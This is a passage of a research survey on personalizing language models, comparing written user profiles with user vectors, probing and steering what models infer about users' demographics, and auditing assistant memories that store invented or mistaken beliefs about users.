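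Online shops have much longer histories for each user, and most represent their customers as vectors. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, use such vectors to train a profile writer. Their method, BLUE, has a small language model write several profiles for each customer. A separate embedding model, which stays fixed, converts each profile into a vector and compares it with vectors for products. The main part of the reward is

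$$\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between the profile and the product the customer bought next, each $s_j$ is the similarity between the profile and some other product, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the reward. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and a profile has a similarity of 0.6 to the purchased product and 0.5 and 0.4 to two others, the reward is −0.41. If the first similarity were 0.7 instead, the reward would be −0.17.

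BLUE averages this with a mirrored term, which is higher when the product is closer to this customer than to other customers. It calculates the result for the profile alone and for the profile combined with the last ten purchases. A profile earns a further reward of 1 if the language model can use it to pick the next purchase in a multiple-choice question. Training then favours profiles that score higher than the average profile for the same customer.

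Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on purchases of clothing, shoes and jewellery from Amazon and tested it on other Amazon departments and on Google reviews of local places. Each test mixed the item a person chose next with 99 random ones. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each method ranked the chosen item in its top ten. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Google |
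|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed embedding model* | | | | | |
| Full history as text | 17.5 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| Untrained profile | 20.6 | 39.8 | 19.8 | 31.8 | 33.5 |
| BLUE profile | 26.6 | 46.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| BLUE profile and last ten items | 30.6 | 51.6 | 26.7 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| *Further training on clothing* | | | | | |
| Vector recommender (SASRec) | 52.6 | 37.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 34.0 |
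| Last ten items as text | 36.6 | 46.5 | 29.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 |
| BLUE profile and last ten items | 40.6 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 42.4 | 48.4 |

SASRec, which turns a sequence of purchases into a user vector, did much better than BLUE on clothing, the category it was trained on, but worse on everything else. SASRec probably learned which clothes people buy one after another, whereas a written profile can describe a liking for practical, inexpensive things, which also applies to electronics.

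The profile accounts for only part of this lead. After the embedding model had also trained on clothing, a plain list of the last ten items beat SASRec in every new domain. Adding a BLUE profile gained another 1 to 4 points. Most of the transfer thus came from describing purchases in words and comparing whole descriptions.

When every method could train on the domain where it was tested, vector recommenders ranked the right item in the top ten more often than BLUE did in all five domains except Google reviews.

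### When a short profile loses too much

*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared written profiles with retrieval, which searches the user's history for the items most similar to the current request and puts them in the prompt. Each profile was limited to about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) and contained a summary of preferences, a few examples and some rules. The language model tested the profile on part of the user's own history, rewrote it to fix the mistakes, and kept the new version only if it did no worse.

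The comparison used two tasks with 200 users each. One was to predict which of 15 categories a person would assign to a news article. The other was to predict how many stars a person would give a product.

| Information in the prompt | News category, % correct | Star rating, average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | 66.5 | 0.565 |
| The user's profile | 74.5 | 0.455 |
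| Five retrieved items | 76.5 | 0.285 |
| Twenty retrieved items | 79.0 | 0.250 |
| Full history | 71.5 | 0.280 |

For news, the gap between the profile and five retrieved items was not statistically significant, though a test with 200 users could easily miss a difference of several points. For ratings, retrieval was clearly better. A rule such as "files stories about elections under politics" is enough to choose a category, but "a fairly generous reviewer" is too general to settle whether a kettle with a loose lid gets three stars or four, which can be determined from past reviews of similar products.

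BLUE had the same weakness. When a language model predicted ratings from BLUE profiles alone, its average error was between 1.5 and 1.8 stars, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 when it used the full history. Adding the last ten items to the profile removed most of the difference.

The first version of the profile brought essentially all of the gain, and rewriting it further did not help. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, instead tried to improve the instruction for writing profiles. Their method, MUSE, starts with one handwritten instruction for all users. A language model uses it to write profiles for 40 training users, then revises the instruction based on the wrong predictions those profiles led to. The version that works best for 30 other users is then used unchanged for 200 new ones.

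The revised instruction gave 76.5% accuracy on news, compared with 77.5% for the original. On ratings, its average error was 0.425, compared with 0.400 for the original. Neither difference was significant. In a control experiment, Byrne and colleagues revised the instruction using profiles built from the wrong people's histories, and the result was again statistically indistinguishable.

They conclude that the training score does not depend on whether a profile is the user's own or a stranger's, so the method cannot learn personalization from it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that MUSE failed. On news, the 30 validation users' own histories scored 3.3 points higher than other people's, but the 95% interval ran from −5 to +11.7 points. That range includes the 8-point advantage that Yoon and colleagues found for a user's own profile over someone else's, so a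 larger group of validation users might have shown that the score does depend on whose history it is.

The two September studies also don't count as independent evidence. They report identical main scores for every baseline they share, although one describes a model with about 7 billion parameters and the other a model with 30 billion. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so probably at least one description is wrong or the studies share results. Both studies compare ways of using text, and neither tested a user vector.

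### Can users correct what they can read?

Supporters of written profiles often argue that people can inspect and correct them. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) say that text lets people edit and control their profiles, and Nam and colleagues suggest inviting users to edit their summaries. Neither study tested this. The survey *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) says more cautiously that an editable profile could "in principle" let users fix a system's errors.

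Text is easier to read than a vector, but users can correct their recommendations by editing a written profile only if the system responds properly to the edits. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested this on a film recommender that predicts ratings from a written profile. They changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers. Predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 stars, with about the same increase for romance, action and crime films. Crime films moved up only about 4 places out of 330, which was not statistically significant. A user could make this edit and still get essentially the same recommendations.

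In a test where guessing would place a film the user liked at the 50th percentile on average, the written-profile method placed it at the 51st or 54th, depending on the description of the film. User vectors trained to predict ratings reached the 55th, while vectors trained to rank films reached the 81st. The written format was therefore probably not the cause of the profile method's low score. Training on ratings seems to have taught the models how generously each user rates films instead of which films the user prefers.

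Edits worked better in other systems. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two computer scientists improved search results by editing profiles. They worked on 45 queries and had to study the profiles first, because the profiles were not their own. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested edits to preferred colours and types of clothing. Two language models rated the meaning of the rest of the profile as unchanged in over 98% of cases, but no users checked this.

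*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) presents the original version of the film recommender. Master's students judged whether sample profiles met four criteria, but a language model made the edits.

None of these studies asked people to find mistakes in their own profiles, correct them, and judge whether the system then served them better. The studies also didn't compare the effort of correcting a profile with that of correcting a vector through new choices. People may not want to do either. In the robot study by Peng, Bobu and colleagues, participants found editing a list of features more demanding than stating what they wanted.

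The form of a profile can also affect whether a model reinforces biases. *ReLay* (2026) compared ways of personalizing plain-language summaries and found that prompts with a user profile generally worked better than retrieval. But the odds of reinforcing a bias were about 31 times as high when the profile was written as a life story as when it listed the same kind of information in structured form. This figure covers only models that reinforced a bias at least once, which excludes GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

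### Which tasks suit text and which suit vectors

Liu and colleagues made the widest comparison. Their 8-billion-parameter model, AlignXplore+, writes summaries of a user's preferences for other models to use. They compared it with TALLRec, a model of the same size fine-tuned to predict choices directly from the user's raw history. TALLRec scored higher on all three recommendation tests, with 97.9% against 75.8% on films. The summaries scored higher on every test of which reply a user would prefer except PersonaMem, with 86.3% against 70.2% on a test of style.

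Summaries based on people's choices between replies also predicted which news they would click on, with 74.9% accuracy. TALLRec scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. When predicting choices between replies from news clicks, both methods scored close to 50%, probably because news clicks reveal little about how someone likes to be answered. The researchers had to build these paired histories from existing datasets, so transfer between real services remains untested.

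Written profiles therefore seems to suit preferences that a few sentences can express, particularly when a system must apply them to a new subject or use them with another model. Vectors suit ranking products within a familiar domain, where many small regularities in behaviour add up. The best evidence supports keeping some of the original records to predict a person's exact ratings.

New methods increasingly combine written profiles with vectors. BLUE converts its profiles into vectors to rank products, and most of the reward used to shape the profile text also comes from vectors. Without that part of the reward, its top-ten score on books fell from 51.6% to 41.2%. Without the multiple-choice reward, the score did not change, but the profiles became less useful for answering questions in words. Profile-to-PEFT also combines the two approaches by turning a written summary into an adapter.

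PLUS and BLUE reward wording that improves another model's predictions, whether or not the user would recognize the description. This could make profiles less trustworthy to readers, because a false phrase might still improve predictions by moving a vector in a useful direction. Neither study asked users whether their profiles were true.

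## Probes of what language models infer about their users

A language model can infer things about a user from clues in the conversation, even when no written profile states them and nobody designed a user vector for them. Users can read a written profile, which may be wrong, but they can't directly read these inferences. Researchers look for the inferences in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while it processes text.

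### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on conversations with users whose gender, for example, they know, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They leave the model unchanged and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{woman}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

matches the known labels as well as possible. With more than two groups, the probe has one weight vector per group and picks the group with the highest score.

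Suppose $h$ has only two entries, (1, 0.5), and training gives $w$ = (2, −1) and $b$ = 0. The score is 1.5, so the probe puts the probability that the user is a woman at 82%. Researchers can also use $w$ to edit the activations, which they call *steering*. Adding $-0.6w$ changes $h$ to (−0.2, 1.1), which lowers the score to −1.5 and the probability to 18%.

Adding $Nw$ always changes the probe's score by $N\lVert w\rVert^2$, but it changes what the model writes only if the model uses that direction. Testing that requires an experiment.

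### The dashboard study

In 2024, a prototype chatbot called TalkTuner used linear probes to show people what its model had inferred about them. Its developers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B as it processed these conversations. One set of probes read the activations after an added prompt about the user, and was 94% to 98% accurate. A second set, used for steering, read them at the end of the user's message and was 91% to 96% accurate.

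A dashboard beside the chat displayed the readings and let users change them. When they changed a reading, the system edited the model's activations towards the chosen group, which changed the answers. Users liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only short sequences of words and letters. The table gives the percentage of users each method classified correctly.

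| Attribute | Text classifier | Reading probe | Steering probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The role-played users' wording revealed who they were, so a probe could score well just by detecting that wording in the activations. Garg concludes that the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. This criticism does not affect the steering results, which are separate evidence.

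### Putting stereotypes into conversations

TalkTuner's conversations also mixed stereotyped hints with other clues. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated the two by writing the user's side of each conversation from templates. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups, such as miso soup with Asian people, beer with men, and going to the mall with teenagers.

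Each conversation opened with a greeting in which the user either stated their group or revealed nothing about it. In each of the six rounds that followed, the user mentioned an item and asked for advice, and the model replied. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group. When the user had stated a group, the stereotypes always concerned a different one. This gave 14,000 conversations each for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

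The researchers took measurements after the greeting and after one, three and six further rounds. They temporarily added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for age, race or socioeconomic status, and measured two things:

- A probe classified the activations. It had a "no information" category and had learned only from greetings, on which it reached 100% accuracy.
- *Surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, showed which group the model considered most likely to come next.

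They also asked the model a direct question ("What is my gender?") and five indirect ones, such as a request for books about people from the user's background. They counted the answers that mentioned only the group in question. None of these additions stayed in the conversation.

When users stated their group and then discussed neutral items, Llama's probe still picked the stated group at least 91% of the time after six rounds. For most attributes, the accuracy of Gemma's probe dipped after the first round and then levelled off or recovered. The accuracy of OLMo's probe fell steadily, from 100% to 44% for gender. But the stated gender still had the lowest surprisal in 90% of OLMo's conversations, so the model had probably kept the information and the probe had failed to detect it. The probe was trained on greetings and may not work well six rounds later.

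### When users do not state their identity

The next table covers users who never stated their group. Each cell compares neutral conversations with conversations full of stereotypes about that row's group. The first three columns show how often the probe picked that group after six rounds, and the last three show the share of indirect answers that mentioned only that group. All values are percentages.

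| Group | Gemma, probe | Llama, probe | OLMo, probe | Gemma, answers | Llama, answers | OLMo, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35.6 → 92.6 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 20.4 → 40.2 | 18.2 → 20.9 | 9.0 → 15.0 |
| Men | 60.6 → 71.9 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 10.5 | 19.8 → 34.6 | 7.7 → 8.2 | 20.9 → 26.5 |
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.0 → 24.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 2.1 → 25.8 | 2.9 → 4.5 |
| Black | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 7.4 → 16.0 | 31.3 → 32.5 |
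| Hispanic | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.0 → 5.4 | 0.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 34.3 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| White | 7.9 → 26.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Children | 100 → 99.8 | 90.4 → 94.8 | 0.9 → 35.5 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 1.6 → 3.0 | 9.2 → 5.5 |
| Teenagers | 0.0 → 41.8 | 0.0 → 20.3 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 2.2 → 9.1 | 15.4 → 17.6 |
| Adults | 0.0 → 10.6 | 0.0 → 11.7 | 0.2 → 8.6 | 5.0 → 9.9 | 14.3 → 15.6 | 12.3 → 15.6 |
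| Older adults | 0.0 → 21.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 1.5 → 0.1 | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| High status | 19.3 → 66.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Low status | 77.0 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Stereotypes clearly changed the probe readings for Gemma and Llama, most of all for race. After six rounds of neutral conversation, Gemma's probe classified every user as a child, which suggests it had stopped working as intended. The changes are therefore more informative than the absolute readings.

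The probes' readings also predict the models' answers poorly. After stereotypically Asian conversations, Gemma's probe picked "Asian" almost every time, but Gemma's answers hardly ever mentioned that group. Llama's probe picked "Asian" in only a quarter of cases, yet a quarter of Llama's answers mentioned the group. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The keyword count may explain part of this contrast, because it missed answers that implied a group without naming it. For example, Gemma chose the Lunar New Year for a user who had said they were Asian.

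The models mentioned the stereotyped group in at most about 2% of their answers to direct questions, so a user who suspected a wrong assumption and asked about it would usually have learned nothing.

### When users state a different identity

Suppose Ben says he is a man and then asks about clothing design and other hobbies that people associate with women. The first percentage in each cell below is how often the probe still picked the stated gender after six rounds, and the second is how often it picked the stereotyped one.

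| Stated gender | Stereotypes about | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Men | 69.0 / 29.4 | 55.0 / 38.6 | 1.9 / 6.4 |
| Man | Women | 55.8 / 41.4 | 60.6 / 28.6 | 42.2 / 0.0 |
| Non-binary | Women | 37.1 / 59.8 | 89.3 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 0.0 |
| Non-binary | Men | 27.4 / 56.4 | 77.2 / 19.5 | 18.5 / 12.9 |

With neutral topics, the probes for Gemma and Llama picked the stated gender at least 84% of the time. For OLMo, that figure was only 9% for women, so its row for women shows little about stereotypes.

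Results for race differed more between models. When users said they were Black and then mentioned stereotypically Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe picked "Black" 24% of the time and Llama's picked it 99% of the time. For age and socioeconomic status, both models' probes mostly still picked what users had stated.

Stereotypes affected some answers too. For non-binary users with stereotypically female interests, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only the stated gender fell from 56.9% to 31.4%, while the share that mentioned only women rose from 13.5% to 26.3%. For Black users with stereotypically Hispanic interests, the share of Llama's answers that mentioned only Black people fell from 94.9% to 74.8%, although the probe's output barely changed. So answers can change without a visible change in the probe's output, and vice versa.

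### Correcting the representation

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering. They multiplied the probe weights for the stated group by a fixed factor and added them to the activations in ten later layers. They evaluated the result using surprisal and the models' answers, which avoids the circularity of using the same probe to make and check the edit.

The edit worked well when the user had stated an identity. The stated group became Gemma's most likely continuation in 69% to 100% of conversations across all combinations of age, gender and race. The table shows the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only the stated group.

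| Stated group | Stereotypes about | Neutral topics | Stereotypes | Stereotypes with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Men | 52.0 | 41.4 | 68.5 |
| Man | Women | 56.5 | 46.4 | 81.4 |
| Non-binary | Women | 56.9 | 31.4 | 76.1 |
| Non-binary | Men | 56.9 | 26.7 | 72.6 |
| Black | Asian people | 57.4 | 49.8 | 88.1 |

Steering more than cancelled the effect of the stereotypes, since in every row the model mentioned the user's group more often than it had after neutral topics. The group was supposed to matter for the indirect questions, but Ben might not want his gender to come up this often. Stronger edits eventually produced nonsense, such as a story that endlessly repeated a phrase containing the word "son".

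Steering towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had not stated an identity. It slightly reduced Gemma's mentions of women and men, but Llama's mentions of Hispanic people rose from 34.3% to 42.0% and OLMo's mentions of Black people rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. This may be because the probe learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hi, how are you?", so its weights may represent a bare greeting rather than the absence of an assumption. The method can replace a wrongly inferred identity with one the user states, but it does not provide a neutral starting point for users who would rather not state one.

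### Names, jobs and sports in newer models

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found similar inferences in Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B. They trained probes on users who stated their gender, race and class while also describing somebody else ("my neighbor is rich"), so that the probes could distinguish the user from the other person. They then tested the probes on users who gave only indirect clues.

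In Magistral, the gender probe rated a user with a typically female first name as more female than one with a typically male name about 99% of the time. When users mentioned their jobs, the gender readings closely followed the share of women in each occupation in US statistics, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

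How well probes work probably depends on the form of the clue. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes distinguished wording associated with men from wording associated with women 98.8% of the time, but identified the gender of the name at the end of a message only 71.7% of the time.

Steering along the race direction also changed the models' outputs. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti increased the edit, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from moved from Nigeria to France, or the other way round. This shows the models can use the direction, at least when a question practically asks them to guess ethnicity.

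Career advice is a more realistic test. The researchers gave GPT-5 a list of a user's favourite sports, as if from memory, and asked it to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job. It chose the male job in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men. For sports associated with women, the paper reports 62.5%, but the text describes this as the share of male jobs and the figure caption as the share of stereotypical ones, so the size of the effect is unclear. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". The experiment shows that the listed sports affected GPT-5's advice, but not that an internal representation of gender caused the effect, because outsiders have no access to the model's activations.

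### Real conversations

Real users rarely list one stereotype after another. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) therefore used PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants had described themselves. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B mostly did better than guessing, but not by much. Their best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was asked to name each user's group directly, it did better than always choosing the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

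The researchers also added questions about pay, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation, and compared the advice of Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

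The topics people had discussed mattered more to Gemma's salary recommendations than who they were. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

However, the topics people discuss differ between groups. Younger people more often discussed looking for a job, and models recommended lower salaries after such conversations. A group can therefore receive worse advice even if the model never represents its members as a group, and correcting how the model represents gender or age would not necessarily fix this. Telling the models to ignore user characteristics worked only for the political questions.

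### Readable, used and correct

The low scores on real conversations have several possible causes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's score depends on the model, the sample size, the shape of the representation, and the share of inputs that contain any demographic evidence. Many real conversations may contain too few clues.

A probe's performance also depends on its training data. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 on explicit statements, as the 2025 study had. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new explicit statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations, so the information was present, but in a form the first probes had not been trained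 to detect.

Unlike Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, Holmov and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, whether or not that answer was true. Together, the two studies suggest that probes can read models' guesses about users fairly well, and that many of these guesses are wrong. This interpretation is tentative because the studies used different data and mostly different models.

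A model's guess about its user may also have little effect on its answers, even when a probe can read that guess. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a user's race and gender changed the models' internal estimates of the user's expertise but mostly left the reading level of the answers unchanged, whereas socioeconomic status affected both. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied Mistral-7B as a simulator of survey respondents. The model's internal representations of demographic groups differed in much the same way as the groups' real opinions, but replacing a respondent's whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Intervention experiments are therefore stronger evidence than probe accuracy that a model uses what it infers, provided they include a random edit of the same size for comparison, since any large enough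 disturbance can change an answer.

Holmov and colleagues compress a model's activations after a conversation into a vector of 128 numbers, then add this to the activations of a second copy that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts both steps until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. To change a guess from "male" to "female", for example, the researchers add the difference between the two groups' average vectors. In Llama, this changed 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit on the raw activations and 13% for a random edit. The advantage over raw activations was smaller in OLMo and Qwen, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

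This test again used multiple-choice answers about the user, the kind the method had trained on. The evidence that such edits improve ordinary replies is limited to a few examples, such as a changed film recommendation.

These representations can contain a mistake that the user never sees, because the model may not mention it even when asked. A developer with access to the activations can find the mistake and change it there. A probe finds only the attributes someone chose to look for, though newer tools such as *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Because the model recomputes its activations from the conversation, the system has to apply the correction to every reply for as long as the misleading clues remain.

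Correcting one guess about a user can also change others. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute changed 37% of the model's answers about the other twelve. Someone who corrected an assistant's guess about their gender might therefore also change its guess about their education, without any sign of this in the conversation.

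## Audits of memory and mistaken beliefs about users

A language model's guess about its user normally disappears when the conversation ends, but if the assistant saves it, the guess can affect replies for months, and the user may never see it.

A system can have false information about a user, for example that Chloe is a beginner in statistics when she teaches the subject. This is easy to confuse with a second failure, in which the system is right about the user but repeats the user's own mistake. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user once said that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. An assistant could accurately remember this as something the user believes, and later state it as a fact. Editing the user's profile would fix the first failure but not the second, because in the second case the profile is already accurate.

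### Why a false belief can last

A calculation with invented numbers shows how new evidence can correct a false belief about a user. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that Chloe is a novice, which means odds of 9 to 1, when she is actually an expert. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much likelier each new piece of evidence is from a novice than from an expert. A question about the assumptions behind a statistical test might be four times likelier from an expert. One such question would lower the odds to 9/4, or about 69%, and a second would lower them to 9/16, or 36%, so the assistant would now think Chloe is more likely an expert.

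But the assistant's belief also determines what it shows Chloe. If it offers only introductory material, she may just say "thanks", as a novice would. If that response is equally likely whether or not she is a novice, it multiplies the odds by 1, so the assistant remains 90% sure however many times she gives it. The calculation is correct, but the belief lasts because the assistant never gives Chloe an occasion to contradict it.

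Mistakes in the calculation can make an assistant overconfident about a user. If it starts out 90% sure that the user is a novice and wrongly treats each "thanks" as twice as likely from a novice, it becomes 95% sure after one and 97% sure after two. Recording the user in memory as "novice at statistics" also drops the original 10% of doubt. If the system treats that entry as certain, no later evidence can lower its confidence under Bayes' rule.

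Asking the user breaks the loop. When Chloe is asked "Have you studied statistics?", an answer that an expert would be 20 times more likely to give lowers the 90% to 31% at once. However, answering questions takes effort. *Responsible Personalisation* points out that settings chosen by users are more transparent than inferred ones but put people at a disadvantage if they lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge to adjust them. Chosen settings can also go out of date, because they stay the same until the user changes them. It probably makes sense to ask mainly about beliefs that would affect many later replies.

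The audits below test parts of this loop. None followed real users through all of it, so they don't show how common the loop is.

### Details that users never gave

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make up details about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, such as being a software engineer, having gone climbing last weekend and having a cat. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday present and describing the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the replies. It sorted them into claims that restated a fact, followed from a fact by one common-sense step, relied on a stereotype, or had no support.

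Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were based on stereotypes or on nothing, with an average of 41.6%. Three quarters of these were invented. A person who checked 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

These percentages count unsupported claims, some of which may happen to be true. They also depend heavily on the task: the rate was 27.0% for the birthday present and 57.8% for the home, where the prompt invited guesses by asking what the model *thinks* the home looks like. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain their reasoning, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. An invented sofa does little harm in one reply, but it becomes a problem if the assistant saves it as a fact.

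One possible safeguard is to have the model check its own claims before saving them. Sun and colleagues had each model sort its own claims into the same four groups. The models that classified the fewest claims as unsupported tended to have the most unsupported claims according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60 across the 12 models. Qwen3 8B classified 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 48.7%, while Kimi K2.5 classified 58.2% as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43.1%.

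This is weak evidence that self-reports rank models backwards. The correlation's 95% interval, −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero, and the correlation shrinks to about −0.33 without two small models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The safer conclusion is that models differ in how strictly they apply the categories, so a developer should not choose between models by comparing their self-reports.

Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. Sun and colleagues measured the chance that a model's own score would rank a reply with many unsupported claims above a reply with few. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer could therefore use self-checks to decide which claims to withhold, at least with the better models.

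### How guesses pile up in memory

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which models updated a memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries per round. GPT-5.4 nano replaced about 82% of its entries each round, and its memory stayed at around 15 entries.

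The pilot covered only two fictional people, and its prompt told the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth is largely a result of the instructions. It is more telling that the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a later contradiction, which the prompt allowed. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. But two people provide few contradictions, and it is debatable whether this one was direct.

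Sun and colleagues recommend storing the source of every entry so that the system can distinguish what the user stated from what it inferred, but they did not test this. *ColaBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much such records help. In that study, an assistant answered 349 questions about health and daily life for ten fictional users. It read a summary of each user's circumstances that linked entries to the original messages, and it was prompted to preserve uncertainty when the source left something unresolved.

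The assistant answered 86.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 6.59% for a version without memory, so the questions could rarely be answered without stored information. Of its 48 failures, 17 came mainly from unsupported assumptions about the user. One user took an unspecified prescription pain medicine, and the summary recorded it as an opioid. For another user, the summary correctly said "prescription pain medicine", but the assistant still treated it as an opioid when asked about keeping naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, at home. Accurate records therefore don't prevent these errors if the model ignores the uncertainty in them. A language model sorted the failures into categories, so the count of 17 is less certain than the examples.

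### Unusual users and sudden changes

A system has more opportunities to be wrong about a person who differs from the typical user. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FINPERMA* with 276 fictional investors. Each lived through five to eight events, such as the 2020 market crash or a change in personal circumstances. Fixed rules determined the direction and approximate size of each investor's reaction, and a language model turned the reactions into conversations with a financial adviser. The test had 2,994 questions, most of them multiple-choice with six options.

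All seven models scored 4.5 to 11.2 percentage points lower for investors who did not fit a familiar type. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models falling back on stereotypes. They had labelled each wrong option with the mistake it represented, and the most common mistake was to answer as if the user had no history, which gives their explanation some support. The explanation also fits the evidence from probes that stereotypical interests can override a stated identity. But unusual investors may simply be harder to predict, and the study did not measure how well human advisers would do.

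*The Personalization Mirage* reports that models made unsupported claims less often about people who defied stereotypes (37.0%) than about those who matched them (44.8%). This is compatible with the previous result, though it seems to point the other way, because a model may guess less when the facts about someone are surprising and still be wrong more often about what that person wants.

Wang and colleagues also asked questions immediately after a severe event, when an investor's preferences had just changed. They compared a model that read the full history with the same model using Mem0, a system that extracts and stores short facts from conversations.

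| Information available to Qwen3.7-Max | Questions during the history, % correct | Questions after a shock, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.4 | 51.9 |
| Mem0 | 45.4 | 38.9 |

The gap grew from 8 to 13 points. The model adapted fairly well with the original conversations, so the extra loss probably came from what Mem0 had stored or retrieved. Another memory system, MemOS, scored about the same as the full history on recalling facts (27.7% against 27.1%) but much lower on tracking preferences (31.9% against 52.9%). A short memory entry may record that somebody owns a gold fund but omit the worried remark that explained why.

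Searching the original conversations for relevant passages recovered about 88% of the benefit of the full history, using roughly a tenth of the text. The three systems that store extracted facts or profiles recovered 54% to 79%, though they used somewhat less text. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also wrote the rules that determine the correct answers, and real investors may react to a crash in less orderly ways.

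### Old preferences that compete with new ones

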